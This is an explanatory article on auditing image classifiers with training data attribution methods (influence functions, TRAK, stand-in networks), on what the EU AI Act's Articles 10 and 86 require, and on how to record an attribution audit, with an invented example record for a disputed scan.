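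The runs took roughly 400 hours on one graphics processor, or eight hours per training image. Measuring all 50,000 images would take about 46 years. Wei and colleagues tested whether faster methods could replace further training by computing the cosine similarity between estimated and measured scores. They also ran the comparison on four tabular datasets and one dataset of sentences from film reviews.

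On the tabular data, the dot product of gradients matched the measured scores well after a little further training, but the match got worse as training continued. Influence functions matched the scores more steadily, but never as closely as the dot product did at its best. TRAK did poorly, perhaps because it used only one network. All the methods matched much less well on CIFAR-10, and Wei and colleagues concede that one could argue the methods don't resemble further training there at all. This may be partly because the measured CIFAR-10 scores included some large positive values but hardly any large negative ones.

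This is discouraging for anyone auditing an image classifier with these estimates, but further training is practical for a short list of suspect images. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 runs, testing 20 images with 20 seeds each, plus 20 runs on the full training set, would take about 34 hours on one processor. A larger network would need the same number of runs, but each would take longer.

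An auditor who finds that a network is sensitive to a training image still can't say that the prediction would have been different without it. Wei and colleagues also compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on two of the small tables and found almost no correlation, but they didn't repeat this for images. Agreement could still be better when many images are removed at once, as in the LDS, but a dispute may well involve only one or two.

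Further training did help find wrong labels in the experiments that tested this. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the training examples they were going to leave out. After one more pass of training, the AUROC for finding the flipped labels was 0.63 and 0.76 on two tabular datasets and 0.995 on the film reviews. They report no such test for images, and the three results vary so much that it is hard to guess what one would show.

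### Training a stand-in

If the company supplies the images but not the weights, the auditor can train a similar network on the same images and attribute its predictions instead. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests this with a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to tell cats from dogs. The researchers computed TRAK scores with substitute networks of various designs, training ten of each. They then calculated the LDS against the outputs of ResNet-9s retrained on 50 random subsets of the images.

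| Stand-in | Size relative to the original | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| Wider version | 157% | 0.32 |
| Narrower version | 25% | 0.28 |
| Deeper version | 228% | 0.28 |
| Very small version | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 5.5% | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13% | 0.05 |

The researchers conclude that an auditor who knows the general type of network can guess the details. Most of the table supports this, since even a version with 1.5% of the parameters keeps about two thirds of the score. But ResNet-18, also a residual network, did worse than the plain convolutional network. The researchers explain that the deeper version, almost the same size as ResNet-18, follows the original's layout more closely. An auditor who has heard only that the company uses "a ResNet" couldn't know whether to build that version or ResNet-18,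 so it is worth asking for the exact design.

Querying the original classifier hardly helped. The researchers trained a second set of stand-ins to imitate its outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. The stand-ins' outputs became more like the original's, but the LDS never changed by more than 0.03, and for some designs it fell. Evidently, two networks can produce similar outputs without depending on the same training images in the same way. The researchers conclude that current attribution methods fail for a classifier whose design is secret, even with unlimited queries.

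Even the highest score in the table accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the outputs. The researchers also point out that the LDS tests whether scores are right about networks of a certain design, not about one trained network. A stand-in can suggest which scans a radiologist should read again, but it is poor evidence about why the hospital's own classifier reported fluid.

### What the EU AI Act requires

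The EU's AI Act, amended by a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, contains rules on training data and a right to an explanation. The data rules, in Article 10, apply to high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, management of training data must cover its origin, labelling, possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose.

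The auditor wants to investigate much the same matters, and attribution might help a company look for errors. But Article 10 sets requirements for the data as a whole. It doesn't mention or require tracing a prediction to training examples.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article applies to individual decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention training examples either, and an organisation can explain both points without identifying any.

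Annex III includes emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data, both of which can use image classifiers. The hospital's classifier would more likely count as high-risk under Annex I, because it is part of a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under that annex.

The amendments postponed Article 10 until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give these dates. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

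The date for Article 86 is less clear. Before the amendments, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The amending regulation neither changes the article nor lists it among the postponed parts, so the right formally applies already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027, and it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then.

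The amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, order companies it directly supervises to provide access to their systems and explain them. The Office may appoint independent auditors to help. The provision doesn't mention attribution or a right to retrain. An auditor the Office hasn't appointed may have to negotiate for the images, the weights and permission to retrain.

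### What to write down

A second auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the work and reach the same result. For the disputed scan, the record might look like this (all the entries are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | "Fluid", with a probability of 0.81 |
| Material | Final weights, 5,000 training scans and training code, with a checksum for each file; no checkpoints |
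| Method | Influence functions on all layers, for the loss on "fluid"; positive scores mean support; software version |
| Settings | Damping 0.01, 5,000 steps, both chosen before seeing any results |
| Seeds | 0 to 19 for each version of the training set |
| Images shown | The 20 highest scores out of 5,000, with their ranks and share of the estimated support |
| Inspection | A radiologist found wrong labels on 6 of the 20, and on 1 of 20 random scans labelled "fluid" |
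| Retraining check | Average probability of "fluid" over 20 networks: 0.80 with the original labels, 0.74 with the 6 corrected, 0.79 with 6 random "fluid" scans relabelled; standard error of each difference 0.01 |

In this example the wrong labels supported the prediction, but networks trained without them would usually still predict fluid. Readers who saw only the six mislabelled scans would probably have concluded that the wrong labels caused the prediction.

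The auditor should record the settings because they can change which images appear. Wei and colleagues got a closer match to further training with damping of 0.01 than with 0.001, and the match was still improving as they raised the damping. If the auditor tried several settings, the record should include the list of images from each one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the auditor picked the list that best suited one side. For the same reason, the auditor should decide in advance how many images to show.

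An auditor who can't retrain from scratch can use further training as a check, and should then record the learning rate, the number of extra passes and what they compared the results with. The number of passes matters because, as Wei and colleagues note, nobody yet knows how much further training is right. An auditor who did neither check should say so in the entry and describe the images as candidates for inspection, not as causes of the prediction.
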